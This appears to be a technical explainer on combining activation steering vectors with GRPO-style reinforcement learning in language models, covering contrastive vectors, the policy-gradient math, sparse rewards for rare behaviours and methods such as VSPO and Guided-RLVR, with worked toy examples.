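# Combining steering vectors with policy-gradient reinforcement learning in language models

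## Steering vectors and policy gradients: the background

A language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Developers can change its behaviour after its main training in several ways. One is to add a *steering vector*, a fixed direction in the space of the model's internal activations, which pushes the output toward some behaviour, such as brevity, while it is applied. Another is *policy-gradient reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes many responses, a scoring procedure rewards some of them, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make the rewarded responses more likely.

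Steering vectors and reinforcement learning each have a weakness that the other might make up for. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that appears in the sampled responses, so it can hardly strengthen behaviour that the model almost never shows. A steering vector can bring out a rare behaviour immediately, but the effect stops when the vector is removed. By 2026 researchers had begun to combine the two methods in several ways, all of which depend on how a vector changes a model's activations and how a reward changes its weights.

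### Layers and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It looks up a list of numbers for each token (the token's *embedding*) and passes these lists through a stack of layers. A final step converts the last layer's list for the most recent token into a probability for every possible next token. A sampling program draws one token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. The *weights* are the numbers that define what each layer computes, and they stay the same from one input to the next. The *activations* are the intermediate results, which depend on the input.

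In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, layers communicate by adding their outputs to a running vector at each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the *residual stream* in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. The vector may have hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

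Adding a vector from outside works because it enters the residual stream in the same form as a layer's own output, and every later layer takes the altered stream as its input. Elhage and colleagues point out that information in the stream persists unless a later layer removes it, so a vector added at layer 13 is still available at layer 20 if no layer in between has removed it. They saw hints that some components remove earlier layers' output, so part of a steering vector's effect could disappear before the final layer. Their detailed analysis covers toy models with at most two layers, but transformers of any size share the additive structure.

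### From two sets of examples to a vector

Activation Addition (ActAdd), an early steering method, needs only a pair of prompts, with no optimisation or change to the model's weights. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on the word "Love" and on the word "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted the second from the first. They multiplied the difference by a chosen number and added it to the residual stream while the model continued another prompt. Given "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult and the steered model with a declaration of love. In another test, adding a wedding vector at the best layer raised the share of GPT-2-XL continuations containing wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%.

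A steering vector computed from a single pair of prompts is noisy, because the prompts differ in more than the trait of interest. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) averages over hundreds of pairs. The two prompts in each pair contain the same multiple-choice question but end in different answer letters, one for the behaviour and one for its opposite. Because the question is the same, subtracting one prompt's activations from the other's cancels most of what is unrelated to the behaviour.

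In general form the contrastive recipe runs as follows:

1. Collect a set of texts that show the trait and a matching set that do not.
2. Run the model on all of them and record the residual stream at a chosen layer, either at one position or averaged over the tokens of the answer.
3. Subtract the average of the second set from the average of the first. The result is the steering vector, v.
4. While the model generates text, replace the activation h at that layer with h + βv.

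β is the steering intensity. A negative value pushes the model toward the opposite of the trait, and zero leaves the model unchanged. The method has changed little since 2023. *What Does Activation Steering Control* (2026) still uses the same averaged difference and scaled addition, with random vectors of equal length as a control.

### A toy example in two dimensions

Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers per token and the trait is brevity. Three brief answers give the activations (3, 1), (4, 0) and (2, 2), which average to (3, 1). Three long-winded answers give (1, 2), (0, 3) and (2, 1), which average to (1, 2). The steering vector is the first average minus the second, v = (2, −1).

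Suppose the model is partway through a new answer and the activation is h = (1, 1). For simplicity, assume this is the last layer, where the first number is the score for ending the answer here and the second is the score for continuing. The softmax function, the usual way to convert scores into probabilities, depends only on the difference between them.

| Steering intensity β | h + βv | Probability of ending the answer |
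|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | (0, 1.5) | 18% |
| 0 | (1, 1) | 50% |
| 0.5 | (2, 0.5) | 82% |
| 1 | (3, 0) | 95% |

Each unit of β widens the gap between the scores by 3, but the probability rises by less and less as it nears 100%.

Steering is less predictable in real models because many nonlinear layers sit between the vector and the output. Panickssery and colleagues had to search for a layer where steering worked well, and found the strongest effects around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. In the 13-billion-parameter version, the average probability of the answer that fits "corrigibility" (roughly, accepting correction from developers) was 0.45 with the vector subtracted, 0.57 without it and 0.83 with it added. For sycophancy, the same three figures were 0.56, 0.63 and 0.60, so adding the vector slightly lowered the probability it was meant to raise.

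Larger multipliers also made the text worse, so Panickssery and colleagues limited the range. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (Chen, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) describes a likely cause. Adding a steering vector lengthens the activation as well as turning it, and a large enough addition can move the activation outside the region that the later layers handled in training. Some researchers therefore rotate the activation toward the target direction and keep its length fixed.

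A more basic limit is that the subtraction finds whatever differs between the two sets of examples, which need not be what produces the behaviour. *Policy Gradient Steering* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2026) shows this with a small network that navigates a grid and can reach its goal by an upper or a lower route. At the fork, the network receives the same input whichever way it then goes, so the activations are identical and their difference is zero. Averaging over whole journeys gives a nonzero vector, but that vector reflects where the network ended up after choosing. Adding it barely changed how often the network took the upper route (41%, against 43% with no vector). A language model has an advantage over this network because its activations carry information about the text so far. Still, it seems wise to treat a contrastive vector as a guess about what drives a behaviour until someone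 has tested it by steering.

### Policies, rollouts and the REINFORCE gradient

In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, which gives a probability π(y | x) to each response y to a prompt x. A *rollout* is one complete response sampled from the policy. A *reward* is a number that scores the rollout, for instance 1 if a program finds the final answer correct and 0 otherwise.

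The aim is to choose the weights, θ, so that the average reward J is as high as possible. This average is a sum over all possible responses, each response's probability times its reward R(y), and the weights enter only through the probabilities. Its gradient, meaning the direction in which to change the weights to raise J fastest, is therefore

∇J = Σ ∇π(y | x) · R(y).

Nobody can compute a sum over every possible response. The way out is an identity from calculus, ∇π = π · ∇log π, which turns the sum back into an average over responses that the policy itself produces:

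∇J = average over sampled y of R(y) · ∇log π(y | x).

This is the REINFORCE gradient. To estimate it, we sample some responses, find for each one the change in the weights that would make it more likely, multiply that change by the response's reward, and average the results. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so ordinary training software can compute the gradient. The reward is only a multiplier, so it need not be differentiable and can come from a human rating, another model or a program that checks arithmetic.

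The estimate is noisy when it uses few rollouts. The usual remedy, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is to subtract a *baseline*, such as the average reward, from each reward before multiplying. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged because the average of ∇log π under the policy is zero. The result is the *advantage*, which measures how much better the response did than expected.

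In the toy model, a baseline removes the noise from the gradient estimate without changing its average. Here the model has one trainable weight θ, which adds to the score for ending the answer and starts at 0, so the model ends the answer half of the time. The reward is 1 for ending and 0 for going on. The gradient of the log-probability is 0.5 for ending and −0.5 for going on. Without a baseline, a sample that ends contributes 0.5 and one that goes on contributes 0, for an average of 0.25. With a baseline of 0.5, both contribute 0.25, since 0.5 × 0.5 and −0.5 × −0.5 are equal. One step at a learning rate of 1 then raises θ to 0.25 and the probability of ending from 50% to about 56%.

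### GRPO

Most work that combines steering with reinforcement learning uses *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a variant of proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO gets its baseline from an extra network, typically about as large as the model, that predicts future reward. GRPO drops that network and instead compares each rollout's reward with the rewards of other rollouts for the same prompt.

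For each prompt, the model produces a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G. The advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

In a group of four rollouts with one correct answer, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct rollout gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. With two correct answers, the advantages are +1 and −1. Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, whether or not it affected the outcome. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the reward part of the update.

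Dividing by the standard deviation is debatable because it gives extra weight to groups in which nearly all rollouts share the same result. A lone correct answer among eight gets an advantage of 2.65, whereas subtracting the mean alone would give 0.88. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that drops the division to remove this bias. But doing so also puts less weight on hard questions with a single success, which may be the ones the model can learn most from.

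The full objective, which training tries to maximise, adds two restraints on how far the model may move:

J(θ) = average over rollouts and tokens of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A) − λ · KL(π_θ, π_ref).

The symbol ρ is the *probability ratio*, which is a token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced the rollout. It starts at 1. If an update raises a token's probability from 0.10 to 0.13, ρ becomes 1.3. When ρ = 1, the gradient of ρA equals A · ∇log π, so the first step on a fresh batch is REINFORCE with group-based advantages, apart from the penalty and how rollout length affects the average. The standard version averages within each rollout and then across the group, so a token in a long rollout counts for less than a token in a short one.

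*Clipping* limits repeated steps on the same batch. With ε = 0.2, the clip function holds ρ between 0.8 and 1.2, and taking the smaller of the two terms makes the limit one-sided:

- If the advantage is positive and ρ has already passed 1.2, the objective is flat and the token gets no further push upward.
- If the advantage is negative and ρ has already fallen below 0.8, the token gets no further push downward.
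- In every other case the ordinary gradient applies. A token with a negative advantage whose probability has somehow risen to ρ = 1.3 still gets pushed down.

The last term is the *KL penalty*. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, to penalize the policy for moving away from a frozen reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty. (Many papers call this coefficient β, but here β stands for steering intensity.) *DeepSeekMath* used a coefficient of 0.04, with 64 rollouts per question and a single update after each round of sampling. Lambert reports that the penalty has since become less common and that many training setups for reasoning models turn it off.

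### On-policy and off-policy sampling

The REINFORCE derivation assumes that the rollouts come from the policy being updated, which is called *on-policy* sampling. When the rollouts come from another distribution, such as an older version of the model or a different model, the sampling is *off-policy*, and the formula averages over the wrong distribution.

A comparison in *DeepSeekMath* suggests why this matters in practice. Two versions of a 1.3-billion-parameter model were trained only on correct answers. The first learned from answers the initial model had written, and the second from answers it wrote itself during training. They did about equally well at first, but later the second scored clearly higher on both benchmarks. A plausible reason is that the initial model's answers were similar to the current model's early in training, but no longer were once the model had changed.

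Strict on-policy training is rare, and most systems rely on nearly on-policy data being good enough. Lambert notes that developers often take several gradient steps per batch, and that many run sampling and training on separate processors, with slightly outdated weights on the sampling side. Even with identical weights, the generation and training software can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token.

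Steered rollouts don't fit this scheme well. The model samples them using its current weights but with a steering vector added, so the unsteered policy may give the same text a very different probability. The standard correction is importance weighting, which rescales each sample by the ratio of its probabilities under the unsteered and steered policies.

### What each tool changes, and how to combine them

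Steering changes a model's activations but not its weights, so removing the vector restores the original model. At a single layer, the intervention is one list of numbers as long as the residual stream is wide. A contrastive vector also takes little compute to make. Panickssery and colleagues needed less than five minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning the same model on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two. Reinforcement learning changes the weights, so its effects persist in every later use of the model with nothing added, and undoing them means going back to a saved copy or training again.

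In the toy model, a steering intensity of β = 0.5 raised the probability of ending the answer from 50% to 82%, but the probability returns to 50% as soon as β returns to 0. The gradient step raised it only to 56%, but that change remains in the model. Both interventions changed the scores in the same kind of way, so Turner and colleagues liken steering vectors to "virtual bias terms", where a bias is a constant that a layer adds to its output.

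Adding a steering vector during training can affect a model even after the vector is removed. Chen and colleagues added vectors during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce reference answers, and left them out at test time. The vectors pointed from the model's own answers toward the reference answers. On the grade-school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 64.1% after training with a separate vector for each question, against 59.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. With random noise in place of the vectors, it scored 54.8%, so the direction mattered. On a code-writing benchmark, however, training with vectors made the same model do slightly worse. Adding a vector back at test time did not help.

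There are two main ways to combine steering with policy gradients. In one, the model generates rollouts with a steering vector added, and the update changes the weights so that the model will produce the rewarded rollouts without the vector. In *VSPO*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sample each group of rollouts at several steering intensities and apply the GRPO update to the unsteered policy. *Activation-Space Exploration for Visual and Textual Reasoning with RLVR* (2026) divides the rollouts for each problem among several steering directions and one unsteered route.

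The other way is to freeze the weights and train the vector v. REINFORCE uses the gradient of a response's log-probability, which can be taken with respect to the numbers in v instead of the weights. An optimiser then adjusts those numbers. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) examines steering vectors trained with a GRPO-like objective, and Poupart and colleagues compute their vectors from policy gradients at an activation.

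Some methods belong to neither group. Le, Hua and Chawla (2026), in *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering*, update both a steering vector and the model's weights at each training step. They first adjust the vector to imitate the effect of showing the model half of the solution, using a loss that compares hinted with unhinted responses. They then update the weights with GRPO. They keep the vector in place when the finished model answers questions.

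## Why rare behaviours produce sparse rewards

GRPO compares a group of rollouts that a model produces for the same prompt. A behaviour that appears in none of them earns no reward, so the update cannot reinforce it, however large the reward would have been. This happens more often when the behaviour is rarer or the group is smaller.

### How often a group misses the behaviour

Suppose each rollout independently shows the behaviour with probability p, and earns a reward of 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The probability that no rollout in a group of G shows the behaviour is (1 − p)^G, which is about 92% when p = 0.01 and G = 8. All the rewards in such a group are equal, so it is a *zero-variance group* and provides no learning signal for GRPO.

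Nearly all of the remaining 8% of groups contain exactly one success, which gets an advantage of about 2.65, while the other seven rollouts get about −0.38 each. The squares of these advantages add up to 8, as they do in a group with four successes, where the advantages are +1 and −1. *ThinkPrior* (2026) proves that this total is the same for every group with mixed rewards. By this measure, a rare behaviour gives as strong a signal as a common one when it appears in a group, but it appears in far fewer groups.

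The signal is also noisier. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows that when only one response in the group succeeds, all the update's information about success comes from that response, so its accidental features are not averaged out. Clipping then slows the rise in a rare token's probability. With the usual limit of 1.2 on the probability ratio, a token with a probability of 0.01 gets no further push once it passes 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can reach 1. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a large training system built on GRPO, raises the upper limit to 1.28 for this reason.

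These groups are common in practice, at least for weaker models. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.2-3B never produced a correct answer to 40.2% of the mathematics problems during GRPO training. The share was 10.3% for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.3% for Qwen3-4B, which had already had extensive reinforcement learning.

### What steering changes in the calculation

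Suppose a steering vector raises p, the probability that a rollout shows the behaviour, from 0.01 to 0.2. If it acts on all eight rollouts in a group, the probability that none of them shows the behaviour is 0.8^8, or about 17%. If it acts on only four, the probability is 0.8^4 × 0.99^4, or about 39%.

| Rollouts in the group | Groups with no success | Average number of successes |
|---|---|---|
| Eight at p = 0.01 | 92% | 0.08 |
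| Four at p = 0.01, four at p = 0.2 | 39% | 0.84 |
| Eight at p = 0.2 | 17% | 1.6 |
| Eight at p = 0.5 | 0.4% | 4 |

Steering can go too far, because a group in which every rollout succeeds also has zero variance. Mixed groups are most frequent at p = 0.5, where 99% of groups are mixed, compared with 34% at either p = 0.05 or p = 0.95. Leaving some rollouts unsteered protects against groups in which every rollout succeeds. If the vector always produces the behaviour and the unsteered model almost never does, a group with half its rollouts steered will usually have four successes and four failures.

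The table counts successes but doesn't show how much the unsteered policy can learn from each one. That is a separate problem when the steered text would be very unlikely without the vector.

### Why a behaviour reward is not enough

A common way to encourage a behaviour is *reward shaping*, which adds a second term to the reward:

R = task reward + α × behaviour reward,

where α sets how much the behaviour counts. This changes the scores of the rollouts but not the rollouts themselves. If none of the eight shows the behaviour, the second term adds zero to each of them, whether α is 0.5 or 50.

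Reward shaping changes later samples because each update changes the policy. That can be enough for a trait that varies by degrees, such as length, because some rollouts in any group are shorter than others. It works less well when the group contains only slight variations on the usual style. Suppose a judge rates four responses 25, 26, 26 and 27 for expertise. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the small standard deviation gives advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, so GRPO would give large weight to differences that may be only noise in the ratings.

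Zhang and colleagues tried reward shaping to make Qwen3-4B's explanations more expert in style on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of questions from many subjects. Another language model scored the explanations for expertise. The average expertise score rose only from 26.3 to 30.6, while accuracy rose from 44.0% to 63.5%, so training evidently improved mainly the task reward.

Training for two objectives makes the shortage worse, because the most useful rollouts must be both correct and in the desired style. If 44% of responses are correct, 1% are in an expert style, and the two properties are independent, only 0.44% of responses have both. A group of eight then contains no response with both about 97% of the time.

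A group in which no response is both correct and expert in style can also give a misleading training signal. Suppose that, of eight rollouts, four are correct and plain, three are wrong and plain, and one is wrong but expert. With a task reward of 1 and a behaviour reward of α, the average reward is (4 + α)/8, so the expert response is above average only if α exceeds about 0.57. Below that value, GRPO makes the only expert response less likely, and above it, GRPO reinforces a wrong answer. Adjusting α doesn't solve this, because the group needs a response that is both correct and expert. Correctness can itself be the rare behaviour, as in Zhang and colleagues' test with prompts that push the model toward a wrong answer.

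### How training can make rare responses rarer

A rare behaviour may become rarer during training. *SPS* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this partly to a *squeezing effect*, in which penalising an unlikely response moves probability mainly to the response that is already most likely.

The effect follows from how the softmax function works. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 90%, 5%, 4% and 1%, and the last one gets a negative advantage. A gradient step lowers that token's score and raises each other token's score in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely token gains most. After one step of size 1, the probabilities are about 95.8%, 2.3%, 1.8% and 0.2%. The two middle tokens have lost more than half of their probability, although neither was penalised. If all four tokens had started at 25%, the other three would have gained equally.

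SPS counters this by alternating GRPO with a phase of imitation. This phase takes three of the eight rollouts for each prompt, favouring ones to which the model assigns low probability, and trains the model to make them more probable. The method's full name is *Steering Probability Squeezing*, but it uses no steering vectors. Huo and colleagues measured the share of competition problems that a model solved at least once in 128 attempts. With 3,000 training questions and a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO lowered this share on four of five problem sets, and SPS matched or beat GRPO on all five. The largest gain was from 23% to 37%, which is four more problems out of 30.

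The results for the 7-billion-parameter model support the theory less. GRPO raised this model's share on every set, and SPS trained on 5,000 questions did worse than GRPO on three sets and better on one. Squeezing seems to be a real tendency, but it doesn't always reduce what a model can solve. SPS reuses responses that the model has already written, so it can preserve a rare behaviour but has no direct way to produce a missing one.

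A second cause is that scoring usually gives all correct answers the same reward. An answer type with a small early lead appears in more rollouts, receives more reinforcement and so extends its lead. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues tested this in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), using problems with several distinct correct solutions. Training Qwen2.5-3B reduced the variety of its correct solutions in 14 of 15 comparisons. In one case, the number of Python problems it solved in more than one way fell from 73 of 128 to as few as 22. They also prove that, in a simplified model, a solution type's expected contribution to the gradient approaches zero as the type becomes rare.

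### Other remedies

The simplest remedy is to produce more rollouts. To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour with probability p = 0.01, a group needs about 300 rollouts, and for p = 0.001 it needs about 3,000. *BroRL* (2025) also argues for large groups, because responses missing from a small group can cause an update to lower the total probability of correct answers. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) limits the compute required by allocating more rollouts to harder prompts. But the number needed still grows in proportion to 1/p and can be very large. d'Aliberti and colleagues sampled 512 responses per problem from GPT-5.6 Sol. On Python problems with several hundred valid answers on average, the samples contained between one and four of them.

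The gradient would be small even with unlimited rollouts. In the toy model with one trainable weight, the gradient of the average reward is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but 0.0099 at p = 0.01. GRPO partly offsets this difference by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards.

Raising the *temperature*, a number that divides the scores before the softmax, flattens the distribution, so the model samples unlikely tokens more often. Doubling it from 1 to 2 would raise a token's probability from 1% to about 9% if the token had only one alternative. But it raises the probability of every unlikely token at every position, including those that introduce mistakes. In code training at temperatures of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that higher settings gave better results but risked instability, with the output becoming steadily more random.

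DAPO drops zero-variance groups and keeps sampling prompts until the batch contains only groups with mixed results. Adding this step to its other changes raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 42% to 50%, so it makes better use of each update. For rare behaviours, however, it discards the prompts that the model needs to improve on. With p = 0.01 and eight rollouts per group, filling a batch with 100 useful groups would require sampling about 1,300. *Reinforce-Ada* adds that the filter biases training toward problems of middling difficulty.

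Replay stores earlier rollouts and trains on them again. *ExGRPO* (2025) reports that this helped a weaker model use early "lucky hits". Stored rollouts go out of date quickly because the policy changes with every step, so Yoo, Park and colleagues delete old ones and always mix in fresh ones (*Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, 2026). d'Aliberti and colleagues store one example of each solution type and rehearse all of them equally, which improved accuracy and variety in three models. Replay seems to work well against forgetting, but it can only start after the first success.

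Instructions and hints in the prompt can produce that first success. *Off-Context GRPO* (Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) reports giving a model parts of the reference solutions to hard mathematics problems. The average success rate rose from 9% with no help to 79% with the full solution. But the finished model has to work without the hint. When training treated the hinted prompt as the real one, some methods did worse than plain GRPO in small models. In the worst case, average accuracy was 16.4%, compared with 17.6% for plain GRPO, though this came from a single training run. Using importance weights to correct for the mismatch between hinted and unhinted prompts gave 19.4%.

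Hints don't always work either. Liao and colleagues had models write their own hints from reference solutions, but Llama-3.2-3B still never solved 30.0% of the problems. Zhang and colleagues added a style instruction during sampling and removed it for the update. The expertise score rose from 26.5 to 39.8 on MATH but only from 26.3 to 30.5 on MMLU-Pro.

Finally, developers can fine-tune the model on a teacher's examples before reinforcement learning starts. Zhang and colleagues found that this raised the expertise score on MMLU-Pro to 45.0, but a GRPO stage afterwards brought it back down to 29.1 while accuracy improved. Training on a teacher's text can also make a capable student model worse. In Liao and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on solutions from the larger model DeepSeek-R1 lowered its average on six mathematics benchmarks from 65.8% to 41.5%. Too much fine-tuning can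 bring back the original problem. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports a case in which 85% of GRPO groups had no gradient at the worst point.

### Guided-RLVR: inserting words instead of vectors

Another approach is to steer rollouts by making certain words more likely. *Guided-RLVR* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with connecting words such as "Wait" or "However", which often mark a change of direction in a model's reasoning. A small controller network acts only at the end of a sentence, when the model is uncertain about the next token. It reads the model's hidden state, chooses a word and adds a number δ to that word's score so that its probability becomes 50%. For a word that starts at 1%, δ is ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6. The model then samples as usual, so it may still pick a different word.

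Each group has two ordinary rollouts and eight guided ones. The same advantages train both the model and the controller, and correct guided rollouts get a small bonus if their reasoning makes the answer more predictable. The policy update uses the model's probabilities without the boost and applies no importance weights to correct for the guided sampling. This mismatch is probably milder than with a steering vector, because a promoted word stays in the text and the unsteered model can continue from it, whereas a vector changes the probabilities of all the tokens and leaves no visible cue.

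Yang and colleagues tested two models with two training algorithms, GRPO and DAPO. Guided-RLVR had the highest average score in all four combinations, beating the best competing method by 1.1 to 2.8 points. With Qwen3-4B and GRPO, it averaged 72.6 over ten measures, compared with 60.6 for plain GRPO. With Qwen2.5-7B, the gain over plain GRPO was only 1.8 points. Training took about 13% more computing time.

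Tests of individual components suggest that inserting words was only part of the reason for the improvement. On MATH, Qwen2.5-7B answered 62.1% of problems correctly on a single attempt after plain GRPO and 65.6% after Guided-RLVR. Removing the bonus for predictable answers eliminated this gain, leaving accuracy at 62.0%. Choosing the words at random gave 63.4%, but it lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts to 77.2%, below plain GRPO's 79.4%. The controller had also been trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, an advantage the competing methods lacked. Without that training, single-attempt accuracy was 64.0%.

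More varied rollouts therefore help only if some of them produce the rewarded behaviour. A connecting word can redirect an argument, but probably no single word would make a whole response brief or expert in style. A steering vector can influence such a trait throughout the response if its direction corresponds to the trait.

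## How VSPO trains a model on steered samples

In Vector-Steered Policy Optimization (VSPO), Zhang and colleagues' method, a stronger model first helps construct a steering vector for the model being trained. That model then trains with GRPO on rollouts steered at several intensities, and part of each rollout's reward depends on its intensity.

### Constructing the vector

To make Qwen3-4B explain its answers in an expert style, for example, Zhang and colleagues first have it answer a set of questions in its usual way, allowing up to five attempts per question, and keep only the correct answers. They then have a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rewrite each answer twice, once for experts and once for beginners. They instruct it to use standard notation and skip routine steps for experts, and to use short sentences and explain every small step for beginners.

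A pair of rewrites is kept only if both versions still reach the right answer and differ enough in style. A language model scores style from 0 to 100, ignoring correctness. The expert version must score at least 70 and the beginner version at most 30 (a caption in the paper gives 20). For a confident or cautious tone, the limits are 60 and 40. When the aim is to resist misleading prompts, the two examples must differ in correctness instead. The positive example rejects the wrong answer suggested in the prompt, and the negative example accepts it.

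Without the correctness filter, a style vector could point partly toward correctness, because mistakes might be more common in one style than in the other. The filter still cannot remove every unwanted difference. Expert rewrites leave out steps and are probably shorter, so the vector may well mix expertise with brevity. That seems acceptable because the scoring instructions count skipped steps as a sign of expertise.

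Qwen3-4B could write both versions itself, but Zhang and colleagues note that a base model may not reliably produce two clearly different styles. They also describe having Claude rewrite reference solutions, but their default starts from Qwen's own answers, which presumably keeps the text closer to what Qwen would write.

Qwen then processes 200 such pairs, and the usual contrastive method, subtracting beginner from expert activations, gives one candidate vector per layer. Both answers in a pair follow the original question without the style instructions, so the vector reflects the answers and not the wording of the instructions. The paper does not specify how it summarises the activations of a whole answer. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) shows a common method, averaging over all the tokens in the response.

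To choose a layer, Zhang and colleagues steer the model with each candidate layer's vector and pick the one that gives the best combination of style score and accuracy. They then rescale the chosen vector so that an intensity of 1 moves a response roughly to the end of the observed range of style scores. An intensity of 0.3 should therefore produce a similar change for expertise as for confidence, even if the original vectors had very different lengths. The vector then stays fixed as the model's weights change.

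### One training step

For each prompt, a training step has four parts:

1. The model writes one rollout at each steering intensity, for example −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3.
2. A checker gives each rollout a task reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The total reward is the task reward + αβ, where α is the behaviour's weight, as in reward shaping.
3. GRPO turns the group's rewards into advantages in the usual way.
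4. The training software computes the probability of each rollout's tokens with no vector added, and the optimiser updates the unsteered policy.

Step 4 does not use the vector. The numerator and denominator of the probability ratio both come from the unsteered model, so the ratio starts at 1 even for text that model would almost never have written. VSPO applies no importance weight to correct for this mismatch between the steered samples and the unsteered model.

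The second term of the reward depends on the steering intensity applied to the rollout. A rollout at intensity 0.3 receives 0.3α whether or not it reads like the work of an expert, and no judge scores its style during training. Ordinary reward shaping, by contrast, gives the behaviour reward only to rollouts that show the behaviour.

The policy therefore cannot earn more behaviour reward by improving. When the steering intensities are symmetric around zero, this part of the reward always averages zero across the group. It determines which rollouts the optimiser favours, and the model learns the behaviour because those rollouts usually contain more of it. The model has no style score to exploit, and the reward has no threshold for when the model has become expert enough. Training keeps favouring the positively steered text until something else balances it, such as the task reward or the KL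 penalty, or until steering no longer changes the text.

This can help with a rare behaviour, as an example from the toy model shows. Each unit of intensity adds 3 to the gap between the two scores. Suppose the unsteered model ends the answer 1% of the time. Steering at intensities of −1 and 1 changes that to about 0.05% and 17%. If the rollouts at intensities of −1, 0 and 1 all have the same task reward, their advantages are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. At a learning rate of 1, the average step raises the unsteered model's score for ending by about 0.07. Plain GRPO with three unsteered rollouts and a reward for ending would raise it by about 0.014, because 97% of its groups would contain no rollout that ends the answer.

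### How correctness and steering combine

The table shows the advantages in three hypothetical groups that use the five intensities above. The task reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Steering intensity | −0.3 | −0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct or all wrong, any positive α | −1.41 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Only the first three correct, α = 1 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 1.23 | −1.39 | −0.93 |
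| Only the last one correct, α = 1 | −0.88 | −0.61 | −0.35 | −0.09 | 1.93 |

If all five answers are wrong and α = 1, the rewards are −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3. Their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 0.212, which gives the advantages in the first row. If all five are correct, each reward and the mean rise by 1, so the advantages stay the same. Changing α to 0.01 makes every reward and the standard deviation 100 times smaller, which again changes nothing. (The *sample* standard deviation, which Zhang and colleagues use in their proofs, would make all the advantages in the table about 11% smaller.)

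VSPO can teach the behaviour even from questions that the model always gets wrong. Plain GRPO learns nothing from these questions because all the samples in a group get the same reward.

The group with the first three answers correct has rewards of 0.7, 0.85, 1, 0.15 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.324. All three correct answers get positive advantages, including the one the vector pushed furthest from the expert style, while both wrong answers get negative advantages despite their positive intensities. In this group, correctness determines the sign of the advantage, and intensity only affects the ranking among the correct answers and among the wrong ones.

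This depends on α. The intensities differ by at most 0.6, so a correct answer always has a higher advantage than a wrong one if α is below 1/0.6, or about 1.67. With α = 2, the correct answer at −0.3 would have an advantage of −0.82, while the wrong answer at 0.3 would have an advantage of 0. When α is small, correctness almost completely determines the advantages in mixed groups, and the intensity of the behaviour determines them in tied groups.

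In the last row of the table, only the most strongly steered rollout is correct. Its task reward and its steering intensity both raise its advantage, which is by far the largest. VSPO is designed for cases like this, where steering itself helps the model answer correctly, as it might when the prompt suggests a wrong answer.

A disadvantage is that a lower α cannot weaken the push toward the behaviour in tied groups, which become common as the model improves. If each rollout is independently correct with a probability of 75%, about 24% of groups of five are tied. At 90%, about 59% are. A developer who wants only a slight change of style may therefore need another way to control it, such as stopping training early.

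In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) identify the same loss of scale when GRPO adds several rewards together before normalising them. In their simplest case, two rollouts with total rewards of 0 and 1 get the same advantages as two with 0 and 2, although the better response in the second case satisfied two objectives instead of one. GDPO normalises each reward separately and then takes a weighted sum of the results. If VSPO did this, α would still affect how much tied groups count relative to others.

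When all five rollouts in a group are wrong, the one at intensity 0.3 still gets an advantage of 1.41, so the update makes its wrong answer more likely. If all five make the same mistake, the positive and negative advantages should roughly cancel for the content they share, leaving mainly the difference in style. If they make different mistakes, the update favours the mistakes that happened to occur at high intensity. This effect should average out over many groups, unless steering systematically causes a particular kind of error.

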